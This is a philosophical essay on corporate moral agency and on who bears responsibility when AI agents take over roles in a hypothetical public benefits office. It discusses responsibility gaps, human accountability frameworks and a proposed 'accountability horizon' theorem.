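Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, grants that groups can be agents and asks which people make up the agent when a large company does wrong. His main example is Volkswagen, where engineers directed by management built devices that detected emissions tests and hid how much the diesel cars polluted. If "Volkswagen" means only its managers, blaming Volkswagen adds nothing to blaming them. If it means the whole workforce, it includes people who fitted windscreens or served lunch and had never heard of the devices.

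Strudler compares a company to a ship that three pirates have seized. The pirates agree to sail south and one of them turns the wheel, while the crew they have enslaved scrub the deck. Only the pirates turned the ship. Strudler does not equate companies with slave ships, but he notes that most employees, like the crew, carry out assigned tasks and have no say in major decisions.

He then examines three proposals for tying these employees to the company's acts.

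- Pettit says that members commit themselves to stand behind those who speak for the company. Strudler replies that an electrician agrees to do wiring, and has no reason to promise support for whatever the executives do, least of all fraud.
- French relies on the company's decision structure and on employment. Strudler imagines Gustav, who trims Volkswagen's trees as an employee and later trims the same trees as a contractor. It seems arbitrary that his trimming should stop being Volkswagen's act when his contract changes.
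- The philosopher Michael Bratman includes anyone who cooperates with the rules that the people at the centre set, even if they follow them only for the pay. Strudler objects that Gustav the contractor does this as much as many employees do.

Strudler concludes that the agents inside a large company are at most smaller groups, such as the managers and engineers who planned the fraud together. In the benefits office, the analyst, the lawyer and the director might form such a group, because they worked out the deadline together. The clerk who puts returned letters in a box would not belong to it.

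A realist can question whether every part of an agent must be connected to every act. A woman can sign a cheque even though her kidneys play no part in the decision. Collins, too, requires only that members accept the decision procedure, perhaps tacitly, like a biology teacher who teaches evolution without believing it. Strudler answers that outsiders also recognise that executives can bind a company, so recognising the executives' authority cannot be what makes someone a member.

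Strudler's claim that blaming the company is redundant is less convincing. Blaming the three people who adopted the deadline does not cover a policy that continues for years after they leave. Strudler could blame their successors for keeping it, but if each successor had a good excuse, some blame would be left over for the realist to explain. His argument works best for a secret wrong in a huge company. In an office of twelve where everybody knows about the deadline and has a say in how it works, the group agent might well be the whole office.

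### Whether blame needs something that can feel guilt

Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that corporations are conversable and that any conversable agent is fit to be held responsible. The objection from consciousness is to the second claim. Blaming someone partly means being angry with them and wanting them to feel guilty, and an organisation cannot feel guilty even if it apologises and changes its rules.

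*Zombies Incorporated* bases the objection on how we treat organisations. It defines a standard agent as one with the same type of psychology as a human being, and argues that we owe any such agent an important kind of moral concern. We do not owe companies this concern, it argues, and few people would think that merging two ministries was anything like killing someone. Companies are therefore not standard agents. The paper suggests that they lack this status because they have no experiences. They resemble the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which behave like people but feel nothing, and they only mimic agency.

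The philosopher Kendy Hess argues that an organisation can be a moral agent without having feelings or being a person. She answers an older argument that if companies were moral agents, they would be persons and would have the rights of persons, which is absurd. In her view, companies lack those rights because the rights protect beings that can suffer hunger or humiliation, but a company can act on moral reasons without being able to suffer. Hess and Gunnar Björnsson also argue that an organisation can have states that function as blame or anger does in a person. The same reasoning can apply to guilt. If the office recognises that it wronged the cleaner, repays her and looks for others in her position, it does most of what guilt would lead a decent person to do.

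Collins objects that this answer would also apply to complex machines, which could have states that function as moral judgements but which, she assumes, would still not be blameworthy. She gives three reasons why blame requires feeling: deserving blame involves being able to suffer, blame aims to produce remorse, and the change from blame to forgiveness depends on feelings. She therefore accepts the premise of the consciousness objection, but argues that organisations meet the requirement through their members.

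According to Collins, a blameworthy agent needs the capacity for moral self-awareness, a felt awareness that "I have done wrong". An organisation has this awareness when a member feels it within the remit of their role, because of the role, while performing it, and from the organisation's point of view. Suppose the director reviews complaints as part of his job, reads the cleaner's file and feels, from the office's point of view, that it has wronged her. Collins would count this as the office's own awareness, but would not count sympathy he felt for her as a private citizen on his way home.

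An obvious objection is that the feeling is still the director's. Collins agrees that it depends on him, but says it also depends on a role and a point of view that belong to the organisation, so it is not his alone. This explains how an organisation could register that it had done wrong. It is less clear how an organisation could suffer for it, since a new director might feel remorse for something his predecessor did while the predecessor feels none. Collins also accepts that organisations can have a limited range of moral rights of their own, a consequence that many critics would consider a reason to reject the theory. Rich (2016), in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, also rejects the usual concession that companies lack feelings, and argues that they are emotional entities.

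Hess's answer is simpler, but it requires accepting that a machine could in principle be blameworthy. Anyone who doesn't accept this will need an answer like Collins's.

### The problem of many hands in the benefits office

If only people can be blamed, it must be possible to identify the people who are to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of telling who contributed what the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials.

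Thompson rejects two common responses. One puts all the responsibility on the person at the top, who may have had little to do with the decision. The other puts it on the group as a whole, which makes it hard to distinguish an official who pushed for the policy from one who fought it. Thompson concludes that officials can still be personally responsible. An official is responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Each excuse has to be examined separately, and many reduce the blame without removing it.

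Suppose the following was true of four people in the benefits office.

| | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Designer (the analyst) | Some claimants have irregular wages | The matching rule and the proposed deadline |
| Approver (the director) | Letters often come back undelivered | Whether to adopt the deadline, and with what checks |
| Manager | Caseworkers have ten minutes for twenty names | Staffing, and what the caseworkers' screens show |
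| Caseworker | No reply has come from this claimant | Whether to reverse the suspension |

The analyst can say that she only made a proposal, but this excuse is weak because she knew about irregular wages and wrote a rule that ignored them. The director is the most open to blame, since he could have required a second attempt at contact. The manager might say that the budget allowed no more staff. That would help him much more if he had warned the director than if he had kept quiet, but it does not explain why the screen left out returned mail. The caseworker, with thirty seconds per name, may not be to blame at all.

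One person's blame for a harm does not generally shrink because others are also to blame. If two people push a car off a cliff together, each can be fully to blame, and a third person helping them would not reduce what the first two deserve. The blame for the cleaner's suspension therefore does not have to be a fixed amount divided among the four. This weakens the argument from the ferry disaster, which treats the individual faults as too small for the harm.

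Realists can restate their argument without relying on a total amount of blame. The two people at the cliff both know what they are doing, whereas in the office one person knew about the wages, another about the letters and a third about the ten minutes. Someone who knew all of this and kept the system running would deserve severe blame, but nobody in the office knew all of it. Pettit adds that the organisation's responsibility does not excuse its members, so a realist can accept all of Thompson's judgements about the four and also blame the office.

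An individualist has two replies. The first is that people who work in a group may owe more care than people who work alone, because knowledge gets divided among them. The director may have had a duty to bring the facts together, and if he had that duty, his failure was worse than it looked. The second is that if everybody met even this higher standard, the cleaner suffered a misfortune for which nobody deserves blame. The first reply covers many real cases. The second is harder to accept when the harm came from a policy that people chose and could have changed, and in those cases the realist better explains why the cleaner's resentment seems justified.

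### What changes in practice

The dispute matters most for punishment. Strudler wants prosecutors to stop charging companies with crimes, because a conviction condemns either something that is not an agent or a workforce that is mostly innocent. He would still take money from the company. He argues that shareholders accept some risk of paying for their managers' wrongs when they invest. That justification does not apply to a ministry, because taxpayers never chose to invest in it.

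Pettit thinks that punishing only individuals would leave a loophole, since people could arrange an organisation's work so that none of them was ever fully to blame. He also suggests that holding an organisation responsible can help it become responsible, much as parents do with children. *Zombies Incorporated* makes a similar recommendation without claiming that companies are real moral agents. It argues that we may treat them as responsible, partly as a bluff, if that makes them behave better.

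People who think companies can be blamed and people who think only individuals can be blamed can support some of the same remedies. *Are corporations moral agents* (2015), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, discusses how one might rehabilitate Volkswagen, and compares changing how a company makes decisions to giving a person therapy. For example, a company that always put beating its competitors first might have to consider environmental effects explicitly. An individualist can support this requirement as a way of changing what the company's managers do.

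The two views also suggest different questions for a parliamentary committee. An individualist would ask the analyst, the director and the manager what each knew and when. A realist would ask them this too, but would also want somebody to explain, on the office's behalf, why its procedures never alerted the people who set the deadline to the returned letters. A committee that asked only about the office would let the director talk about "lessons for the organisation" instead of himself.

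Whether an office can apologise depends on what an apology is. On Ludwig's analysis, a letter from the director admitting the error and promising repayment can count as the office's apology, just as a spokesperson's words count as its announcement. If an apology also requires remorse, an individualist will say that only people can give one, and that the cleaner should hear from those who did wrong. Collins can say that the office itself is sorry if somebody there feels sorry in the right way. Hess would presumably look at whether the office changes what it does.

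The law can treat an organisation as a person on either view. *Making Sense of Corporate Criminals* (Thomas, 2019) sorts defences of corporate criminal law into economic, political and moral-agency theories. Moral-agency theories depend directly on this dispute, because they are about what an agent needs in order to deserve praise or blame, and whether companies have it. Economic theories do not need to settle it, because they treat corporate criminal liability as one more way to enforce rules. The dispute matters even less outside criminal law, since the ministry can own buildings, sign the software contract and owe the cleaner money on either view.

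## What becomes of an organisation's agency when AI agents do part of its work

Realists and individualists both built their theories for organisations made up of people. In a mixed organisation, AI agents make some of the decisions that people used to make. Three main accounts describe what then happens to the organisation's agency. On the structural account, AI agents become part of the organisation's structure, like its rules and filing systems, and people still bear all the responsibility. On the group-agent account, the organisation still acts as a unit but may no longer be the kind of thing that can deserve blame. On the distributed account, agency is spread across people, rules and machines, and never belonged to a single person or body.

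One way to test these accounts is to replace the people in the benefits office one role at a time. Suppose AI agents take over the jobs in this order:

1. The caseworker. An AI agent reviews the suspensions and decides which to reverse.
2. The analyst. An AI agent studies past cases and proposes new matching rules and deadlines.
3. The manager. An AI agent assigns the work and chooses which problems and complaints to pass on to the director.
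4. The director. An AI agent adopts the rules and deadlines, and the minister gets a quarterly summary.

### AI as part of the bureaucracy's structure

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that people must bear all responsibility for what a public body does, however much of the work AI systems do. They start from the sociologist Max Weber's model of bureaucracy, in which hierarchy, fixed procedures and written records let outsiders see who decided what. Officials in this model give up some freedom to act on their own convictions and in return bear little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules.

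They argue that an AI agent cannot take an official's place in this arrangement, because the arrangement works through reward and punishment. An official's dislike of demotion or prison lasts, and nobody can delete it. A developer can build software that responds to penalties, but an operator or an attacker can remove that response almost instantly. They also reject the view that AI is merely a tool, because a tool serves a set purpose in somebody's hands, while AI agents are general-purpose and take steps that nobody directs. They compare AI to the procedures and records that already shape what officials can do. A caseworker can cite a rule to justify a decision without making the rule responsible for it, and she can cite an AI system's output in the same way.

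Schmitz and Bryson want to avoid what they call "ethics sinks", where people mistake an AI system for a moral agent and so fail to notice that nobody is answering for its decisions. They think these come from the way people design systems and organisations, so better design can prevent them. Their Moral Agency Framework has three steps:

1. Maintain clear and just lines of human accountability. The people responsible need real discretion as well as something to lose. Someone who takes the punishment but could not have changed the outcome is what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".
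2. Ensure that people can verify that the system works correctly. They need not understand its inner workings. If a system marks the points on which two documents disagree, for example, a person can read both documents and check.
3. Introduce AI only where it hinders neither legitimacy nor stewardship. Legitimacy here means faithfully carrying out the law, and stewardship means keeping state institutions stable and capable over the long term.

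Under the framework, an official is also legitimate only to the extent that her accountability leads back to elected politicians, who answer to the public. Every AI system, supplier and consultancy must come under such an official. In the benefits office, somebody must be able to trace each suspension from the AI agent through the manager, director and minister to parliament.

Replacing the caseworker can satisfy the first two steps. She had ten minutes for twenty names, which made her close to a moral crumple zone, so the office loses little real accountability when she leaves. The manager could answer for the suspensions instead, if she can change how the agent works and checks a sample of files against the original letters and payroll records. The third step is harder. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that a public service needs officials with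 different moral outlooks, because they correct one another and sometimes question instructions. A dozen caseworkers might include one who always telephones before stopping anyone's money. If a single AI agent handles every claim, the office loses that variety.

Replacing the analyst raises a different difficulty, because Schmitz and Bryson say that AI should not set a bureaucracy's goals or choose between contested policies. An AI agent could list the drawbacks of a fourteen-day and a thirty-day deadline, but the director would have to choose. If an AI agent replaces the manager too, the director sees only the problems that it selects, and he can verify very little unless he has another source, such as the box of returned letters in the post room. If an AI agent replaces the director, the framework no longer works, because the minister is still answerable on paper but nobody exercises the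 discretion that the first step requires.

The framework is a good guide to designing an office, but Schmitz and Bryson are too optimistic about checking its outputs. They say that people can always evaluate outputs as long as a bureaucracy works from human-readable laws and produces human-readable results. Anyone can read the cleaner's suspension letter, but it looks correct until somebody discovers that she has moved. With 10,000 claims a month, checking a sample will reveal the common errors but probably miss the rare ones.

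Their reason for counting only humans as moral agents is also questionable. They say that only humans both understand their duties and respond reliably to penalties. A realist can reply that companies do both, since their lawyers can explain the law to them and fines change what they do. Companies do this only through their members, but the test doesn't rule that out.

### A group agent that may lose its fitness for blame

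List describes organisations as AI systems whose "hardware" is social rather than electronic. A ministry runs its procedures on people, meetings and files, much as a computer runs its programs on chips. Both can be agents without being human, and both can pursue aims that none of their components has. If an organisation is an agent because its parts work together in the right way, it should not matter in itself what the parts are made of.

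On this view the office remains an agent through all four replacements, as long as it still represents claimants' circumstances, has aims and acts on them. It might become more unified, since one AI agent may apply a policy more consistently than twelve caseworkers. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* counts List among the philosophers who challenge the idea of a responsibility gap, because he thinks AI systems might bear responsibility as organisations do. But he thought the AI systems of his time lacked moral judgement, so the office could remain an agent after losing the people who made it a moral agent.

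Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, takes up this possibility. He begins with Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite a known risk. Medical professionals, managers and politicians all made mistakes. Many of them may deserve only slight blame, and he thinks that the state itself was culpable. He expects bodies like these to have AI agents as members in future, and argues that such a body could often escape culpability however badly it acted:

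1. An agent is culpable for an act only if it could bring a grasp of moral matters to bear on that act.
2. AI agents, at least those of today and the near future, have no such grasp either.
3. So a mixed organisation must get its grasp of moral matters from its human members.
4. So it is culpable for an act only if people play an appropriate part in bringing that act about.

The argument depends on the difference between understanding moral matters and being able to apply that understanding. If the office kept an ethics committee but gave it no access to the software, the office would understand moral matters but might still not be culpable for what the software did.

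Storrs-Fox argues that when AI agents replace some of an organisation's members, the remaining people will often not form a group of their own that could be blamed. The left-handed employees of a company are not a group agent, because they have no aims of their own and do not coordinate apart from the company. They would not become one if AI agents replaced all the right-handed employees. Similarly, if only the director and the post-room clerk are left in the benefits office, those two are unlikely to form an agent by themselves. The mixed office of people and AI agents may then be the only group agent to blame.

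### Which roles people have to keep

Storrs-Fox leaves open which roles people must fill. A strict answer would require a person to approve every act. The office would stop being culpable for suspensions like the cleaner's as soon as an AI agent replaced the caseworker, which seems too generous to the office. People still chose the deadline and let the agent stop payments when no reply came, and they could have considered what this would do to someone who had moved. A lax answer would require only that some people who work there have moral understanding, so the post-room clerk would count even though he cannot change anything.

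A more promising question is whether a moral objection could have reached someone able to act on it. The office would be culpable for an act only if at least one person in it met the conditions of knowledge and control that List sets for the whole organisation, and had enough time to use that control.

The director meets this standard for the fourteen-day deadline even after the caseworker and the analyst have gone, because he knows that letters come back and he can change the deadline. He may not meet it for a freak error, such as the agent misreading one oddly worded reply. He may also stop meeting it for new rules if an AI agent proposes two hundred a week and he signs them all, because he has power over each rule but not enough time to think about them.

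By this standard, the manager matters more than her rank suggests, because she decides which complaints go further and the cleaner's adviser can reach the director only through her. If an AI agent answers the adviser with a polite paragraph about fairness and closes the file, the office is no longer conversable in Pettit's sense, although outsiders may not notice. *Find the Gap* describes a similar loss, in which the people inside an autonomous system rarely hold roles that make them answerable to those the system may harm. Collins would presumably also stop blaming the office once nobody there has a role that would let them feel, on its behalf, that it had done wrong.

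Once the director has been replaced too, the office is probably not culpable for the deadlines its AI agents adopt. The ministry may still be culpable for replacing him, since people made that decision and could foresee some of its effects. But blame for replacing him is different from blame for the deadlines, just as blaming a man for getting drunk is different from blaming him for what he then said.

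Storrs-Fox thinks that mixed groups can also help with harm that nobody seems responsible for. If an AI agent acts as a member of a group, its act is the group's act, and the group can answer for it. He therefore suggests that AI agents should act only as members of such groups, as far as possible. His proposal works only if people can tell which group an AI agent belongs to. The office sets the deadline and supplies the claims, but the software supplier built the agent, can change it overnight and may run copies of it for other ministries. As with Gustav the tree-trimmer, the contract may not make clear whose act the suspension was.

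Llorca Albareda, in *Uncovering the Gap*, argues that AI adds no new kind of responsibility problem, and that either the difficulty is the familiar one of many hands or we must accept that collectives can be responsible agents. The benefits office fits this description fairly well, because the dispute over it is largely the one between individualists and realists. But realists must now ask which members can supply the moral understanding, a question they did not face before because almost any adult employee could supply it.

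### Agency spread across people, rules and machines

The structural and group-agent accounts both look for the thing that acts. In *Agents without Agency*, a 2025 conference paper, Timaite and Castelle think this is a mistake because agency doesn't belong to a single thing. They examine six influential definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. In all six, an agent controls its behaviour and shapes it to achieve something. Five treat agency purely as a property of an individual system and leave out accountability. The sixth, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who studied systems of many agents, includes obligations between them. Timaite and Castelle chose the six as typical examples and did not survey the field, but List's minimal definition also leaves out accountability.

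Timaite and Castelle prefer an account from linguistic anthropology in which agency consists of flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability is how others respond to the behaviour, for example by praising or blaming it, accepting that one was entitled to it, or insisting on a duty. Because accountability depends on other people, we cannot tell whether a system is an agent by examining only the system. Observers can also disagree. In one experiment that Timaite and Castelle cite, some people came to see a chatbot as an agent and others did not.

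On this account, the caseworker had agency partly because claimants and superiors demanded reasons from her and held her to her answers. The AI agent that replaces her can also give reasons, but if nobody would think of reproaching it, it has her flexibility without her accountability. Timaite and Castelle argue that companies can benefit from confusion about this, and use the term "agency washing" for attempts to avoid liability by presenting a product as an agent that acted by itself. They want the public and regulators to decide when a system may count as an agent, and compare this to a licence. California, for example, has granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate within set limits.

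They are right that calling a system an agent does not settle who answers for it. The claim that agency depends entirely on how people treat a system is less convincing. The AI agent would have stopped the cleaner's money whether or not anybody regarded it as an agent, and List's definition helps explain why it did. Letting people's reactions decide moral status would also be risky because, as Schmitz and Bryson point out, a company could then win moral standing for its product by advertising it well.

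A related account calls the joint work of people and AI systems "co-agency". *Behind the Paper*, the author's introduction to the article *From Assistants to Agents*, explains that an AI system's apparent initiative depends on human decisions, institutional goals, technical design and governance. The article proposes four dimensions for describing this joint work: initiative, decision scope, oversight and responsibility attribution. They can be applied to the benefits office as follows.

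| Dimension | In the cleaner's case | After AI agents replace the caseworker, analyst and manager |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | The agent runs the checks that the office ordered | AI agents also suggest when the rules should change |
| Decision scope | Suspending payments under a fixed deadline | Reversing suspensions, drafting rules and filtering complaints |
| Oversight | A caseworker sees every suspension | The director sees what an AI agent selects |
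| Responsibility attribution | Four parties dispute it | The director answers for everything, perhaps only in name |

The table shows oversight shrinking as decision scope grows, which a single "autonomy" score would hide. *Behind the Paper* similarly argues that human accountability can erode because roles and boundaries blur, even if the people are still there. The four dimensions describe an office, but they do not establish how much blame the director deserves.

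### Whether spreading agency dilutes responsibility

Critics of the distributed account worry that everyone's responsibility shrinks as the number of contributors grows. If staff, a deadline, a payroll file and an AI agent together caused the cleaner to lose her money, each member of staff can say they were only a small part of the cause. Timaite and Castelle themselves cite sociologist Monica Casper's warning that attributing agency to non-humans can deflect attention from human accountability.

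*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* argues that humans can remain responsible across several layers of delegation. It draws on stories of artificial servants, such as the Golem and the bronze giant Talos, and finds that these servants go wrong because people gave them unclear or conflicting goals. Legends are weak evidence about benefits software, but the same explanation fits an AI agent that stops payments wherever records disagree. *AI and Responsibility* argues that many agents are responsible for the harm that AI causes, and that the challenge is dealing with so many of them in practice. The analyst need not be less to blame because the director was also at fault, just as with the two people who push a car off a cliff.

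People can also obscure who is responsible by assigning responsibility to the wrong kind of thing. Erskine distinguishes individual human beings, whom she calls flesh-and-blood moral agents, from institutional moral agents, such as states and other formal organisations. A third kind, synthetic moral agents, would be machines that could reflect on their reasons and act accordingly. In her view, none exist yet, and current AI systems are tools of the people and states that use them. The benefits office could therefore be a moral agent, although its software is not.

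Erskine warns that responsibility is misplaced when people assume that synthetic moral agents already exist, or that such agents would look like us. She is mainly concerned with war, but the same mistakes are easy to make in an office. A director who says "the agent decided" treats the software as able to take the blame. A fluent letter of apology from the software might lead the cleaner to make the same mistake and stop asking who chose the deadline.

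### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) offer a mathematical version of the worry about dilution in their preprint *The Accountability Horizon*. They claim to prove that, once AI agents are autonomous enough, no allocation of responsibility among individual people and AI agents can meet four basic requirements.

Their model contains a set of people, a set of AI agents and a map of who influences whom. It measures an AI agent's autonomy in several ways, and the theorem uses two of them, each scored from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy is how far the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is how far it forms beliefs independently of the supervisor. The model multiplies the two scores.

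The theorem applies only where people and AI agents influence each other in a loop. For example, the agent's suspensions affect which cases the caseworker reverses, and the agent then adjusts to her reversals. Λ is the lowest product of the two scores among the AI agents in such loops. The four requirements are:

- Attributability: only those who had a causal effect on an outcome get a share of the responsibility for it.
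- Foreseeability: nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could have foreseen that type of outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share reaches a set minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to exactly 1.

The proof considers an outcome that only the members of the loop affect, so that only they can have shares. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that none of them can foresee it with a probability above 1 − Λ, because part of what the AI agents do is hidden from everyone else. If the smallest loop has C members, their shares add up to at most C × (1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, so no allocation is possible when

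Λ > 1 − 1/C.

This threshold, the "accountability horizon", is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for a loop of three and 0.9 for a loop of ten. Suppose the AI agent and the caseworker form a loop of two, and the agent scores 0.8 on both measures. Λ is then 0.64, so each can have at most 0.36 of the responsibility. Together they have at most 0.72, and at least 0.28 belongs to nobody. If the agent never adjusts to her reversals, there is no loop and the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the agent is.

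Tibebu and Shemtaga work through invented examples. In one, a clinical system's Λ of 0.175 is far below its threshold of 0.67. In another, a trading system's Λ of 0.62 is just below the same threshold, and raising Λ to 0.70 leaves a tenth of the responsibility unallocated. They also generated 3,000 random collectives, which all behaved as the theorem predicts. But they calculated the unallocated share from their own formula, and they say these experiments test only whether the model is internally consistent.

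The limit on foresight is doubtful, because a common outcome can be easy to foresee even if nobody can predict what the agent will do in a particular case. If the office suspends 400 claims a month and one in twenty suspensions is wrong, the director can be almost certain that somebody will wrongly lose money next month. One of the bounds on foresight in the preprint's appendix includes the outcome's overall probability, but the final limit of 1 − Λ leaves it out.

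Completeness is also contestable, because it treats responsibility as a fixed amount to divide. Tibebu and Shemtaga support it partly by citing joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each defendant liable for the whole harm. That doctrine leaves no part of the harm unassigned, but it does not divide responsibility into shares that add up to 1. A fixed total also gives odd results. With Λ at 0.64, a loop of two is beyond the horizon but a loop of ten is well within it, even if nobody in the larger loop foresees more than those in the smaller one.

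The requirements leave little room for duties that come with a role. Tibebu and Shemtaga object that making one human overseer carry the responsibility violates both attributability and foreseeability if she had no causal effect on the outcome. An overseer who could have stepped in does have a causal effect, but her share of responsibility still cannot exceed what she could foresee from the information she had. So the director's share is smaller if he never looked into the returned letters, although most people would blame him for not knowing if looking into them was his job.

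The model also treats the arrangement of people and AI agents as fixed during the period it examines, so it leaves out the director's earlier decision to let the agent learn from the caseworker's reversals, although he may be most to blame for that decision. The office itself cannot have a share of responsibility either, because the model divides responsibility only among individual people and AI agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if attributability requires only that the collective as a whole caused the outcome. They associate this weaker requirement with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, but a realist about group agents could accept it too.

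Under the theorem, the ministry can still assign duties before the AI agent starts work. It could require the director to have staff count the returned letters every week and to pause suspensions if the number rises. If he ignores the count, he has failed in that duty, whatever his share of the cleaner's loss under the formula.

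## Whether delegation to AI leaves harm that nobody answers for

A duty to count returned letters protects claimants only from harm that somebody can foresee. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines able to learn will also cause harm that nobody could have predicted, and that it would be unjust to blame their makers or operators for it. Later writers usually start from his argument, including those who think there is no gap.

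### From unpredictability to a lack of blame

The argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for something only if she has control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between different courses of action.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual sets out what the machine will do, so the operator can decide how to use it and answers for the result. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer answers.
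3. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules while it works, in response to people and situations its makers never saw. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. So neither of them has enough control over that behaviour to be responsible for it.

Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer cannot eliminate such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias also thinks that supervision would not always help. He describes software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas where no senior pathologist is available. The software would be unnecessary if a pathologist could check every result.

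He concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap in its moral practice and laws.

The weakness is in the move from the third step to the fourth. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may know how well its lifts perform overall, but he dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that any particular lift will work. Blame does not usually require that much foresight. A director who knows that some suspensions will be wrong can require a telephone call before each one, even though he cannot predict which claimants will need it. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers. This concession matters more than it may seem, because people control whether to sell or install a machine.

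List adapts a more exact definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. There is a responsibility gap when three things are true:

- Something that is merely a minimal agent, able to act but not to bear responsibility, does a certain thing.
- Nobody else is fully responsible for it.
- A normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it.

Comparing the AI agent with a human caseworker rules out some cases that look like gaps in responsibility. Suppose the payroll file described the cleaner's back payment only as "wages". A careful caseworker might also have mistaken it for a pay rise, and nobody would have blamed her, so the cleaner would have been unlucky with or without an AI agent. If the entry said "arrears, one-off", a caseworker who missed it would have been careless. In that case, the agent's mistake leaves a gap unless somebody else is fully responsible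 for it.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the current concept of a responsibility gap is defective and divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". It helps to distinguish a harm for which nobody is to blame from one for which somebody is to blame but outsiders cannot find out who.

### Four kinds of gap in one office

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of several gaps. Each of the four gaps they identify could occur in the benefits office.

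| Gap | What is missing | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | The supplier updates the agent in the week that the tax authority changes its payroll format. Both take reasonable care, but together the changes make the agent misread back pay |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain what they did to one another | The caseworker upholds a suspension on the agent's advice and cannot tell the cleaner why |
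| Public accountability | A public body's explanation of its conduct to a forum | A parliamentary committee asks how the agent matches records, and the supplier calls the method a trade secret |
| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm, and who can do it | The supplier's engineers try to find more mismatches and never ask what happens to people whose letters go astray |

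Some of these gaps have little to do with machine learning. In older public offices, caseworkers who met claimants had considerable discretion. Automated systems moved much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private firms and whose decisions outsiders seldom see. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors for American states who could not or would not explain errors in welfare software. A fixed rule written by a secretive contractor could produce the same gap in public accountability as an AI agent.

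A gap in active responsibility can arise because people do not know their duties, or because they know them but cannot carry them out. An engineer may believe that addresses are the ministry's responsibility. The caseworker may know that she ought to question suspensions, but lack the training or confidence to overrule the software when her manager wants the list finished by five.

One gap can exist without the others. In the first version of the cleaner's case, there is plenty of blame to assign, since the director knew that letters came back undelivered, but the cleaner might still never get an explanation. A remedy for one gap may therefore leave the rest open, which is why Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "solutionism", the belief that a new technique or law will be enough. For example, if the ministry compensated the cleaner from a fund, she would still have no explanation, and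 the engineers would still be looking only for mismatches.

### Whether unpredictability excuses anyone

The most direct answer to Matthias is that people choose to use unpredictable systems and must answer for that choice. John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, reports a strong version of this answer by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. Suppose hospital managers have to divide money between treatments and leave the decision to a machine. Di Nucci thinks they are just as responsible for the result as if they had divided the money themselves, because handing the decision over was their way of making it.

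This seems right for results that the managers could expect, but less convincing for a freak error. A person who hires a well-qualified driver with a clean record is responsible for hiring him, but we do not blame her for every crash he has. Danaher similarly says that a decision to delegate can be justified and blameless even if the decision that follows is not.

Peter Königs accepts that autonomous systems can leave gaps in responsibility, but thinks we need not worry much about them. According to his critic Marc Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), Königs argues that a system's autonomy does not excuse anyone who was negligent, reckless or malicious, and that gaps arise only where nobody was. A careless engineer can therefore still expect blame and has a reason to be careful. Königs offers this as an answer to what he considers the most compelling worry,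 that people who will never be blamed are under no pressure to prevent harm.

Champagne replies that a harmless responsibility gap makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody. He reasons that responsibility is a good thing and a gap is a lack of it, so anyone who admits a gap exists has admitted a problem. He also argues that the makers of a truly autonomous robot have no say in what it decides, so calling them negligent would be misplaced.

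Champagne's argument from the meaning of the words shows only that a gap is undesirable to some degree, and Königs could agree but think the degree small. Champagne's other argument requires a very demanding idea of autonomy, something like free will. He says that if a manufacturer had any input into what a robot did, the robot was not truly autonomous. The agent in the benefits office suspends payments because people set it up to do so. Its behaviour comes nowhere near Champagne's standard, so his argument does not apply to cases like the cleaner's.

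Königs's position has a practical difficulty, though. The threat of blame keeps engineers careful only if people can tell careful work from careless work, and with a new technology they often can't. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise this objection against Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI systems to bridges. A bridge can collapse even when everyone involved did their job properly. Simpson and Müller think society can accept this if engineers have made failure as unlikely as technologically feasible and the technology reduces both the total risk and the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that bridge-builders have settled standards of care, and that the dispute is about whether anyone can set such standards for AI.

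That objection is fair for the first ministry that buys an AI agent, but weaker for the next one. Once the cleaner's case is public, another ministry that buys the same software and does not test it on people with irregular wages can hardly claim that nobody knew. The requirement about each person's risk also matters a good deal for benefits. If an agent halved wrongful suspensions overall but doubled them for claimants with irregular wages, Simpson and Müller's test would count against using it.

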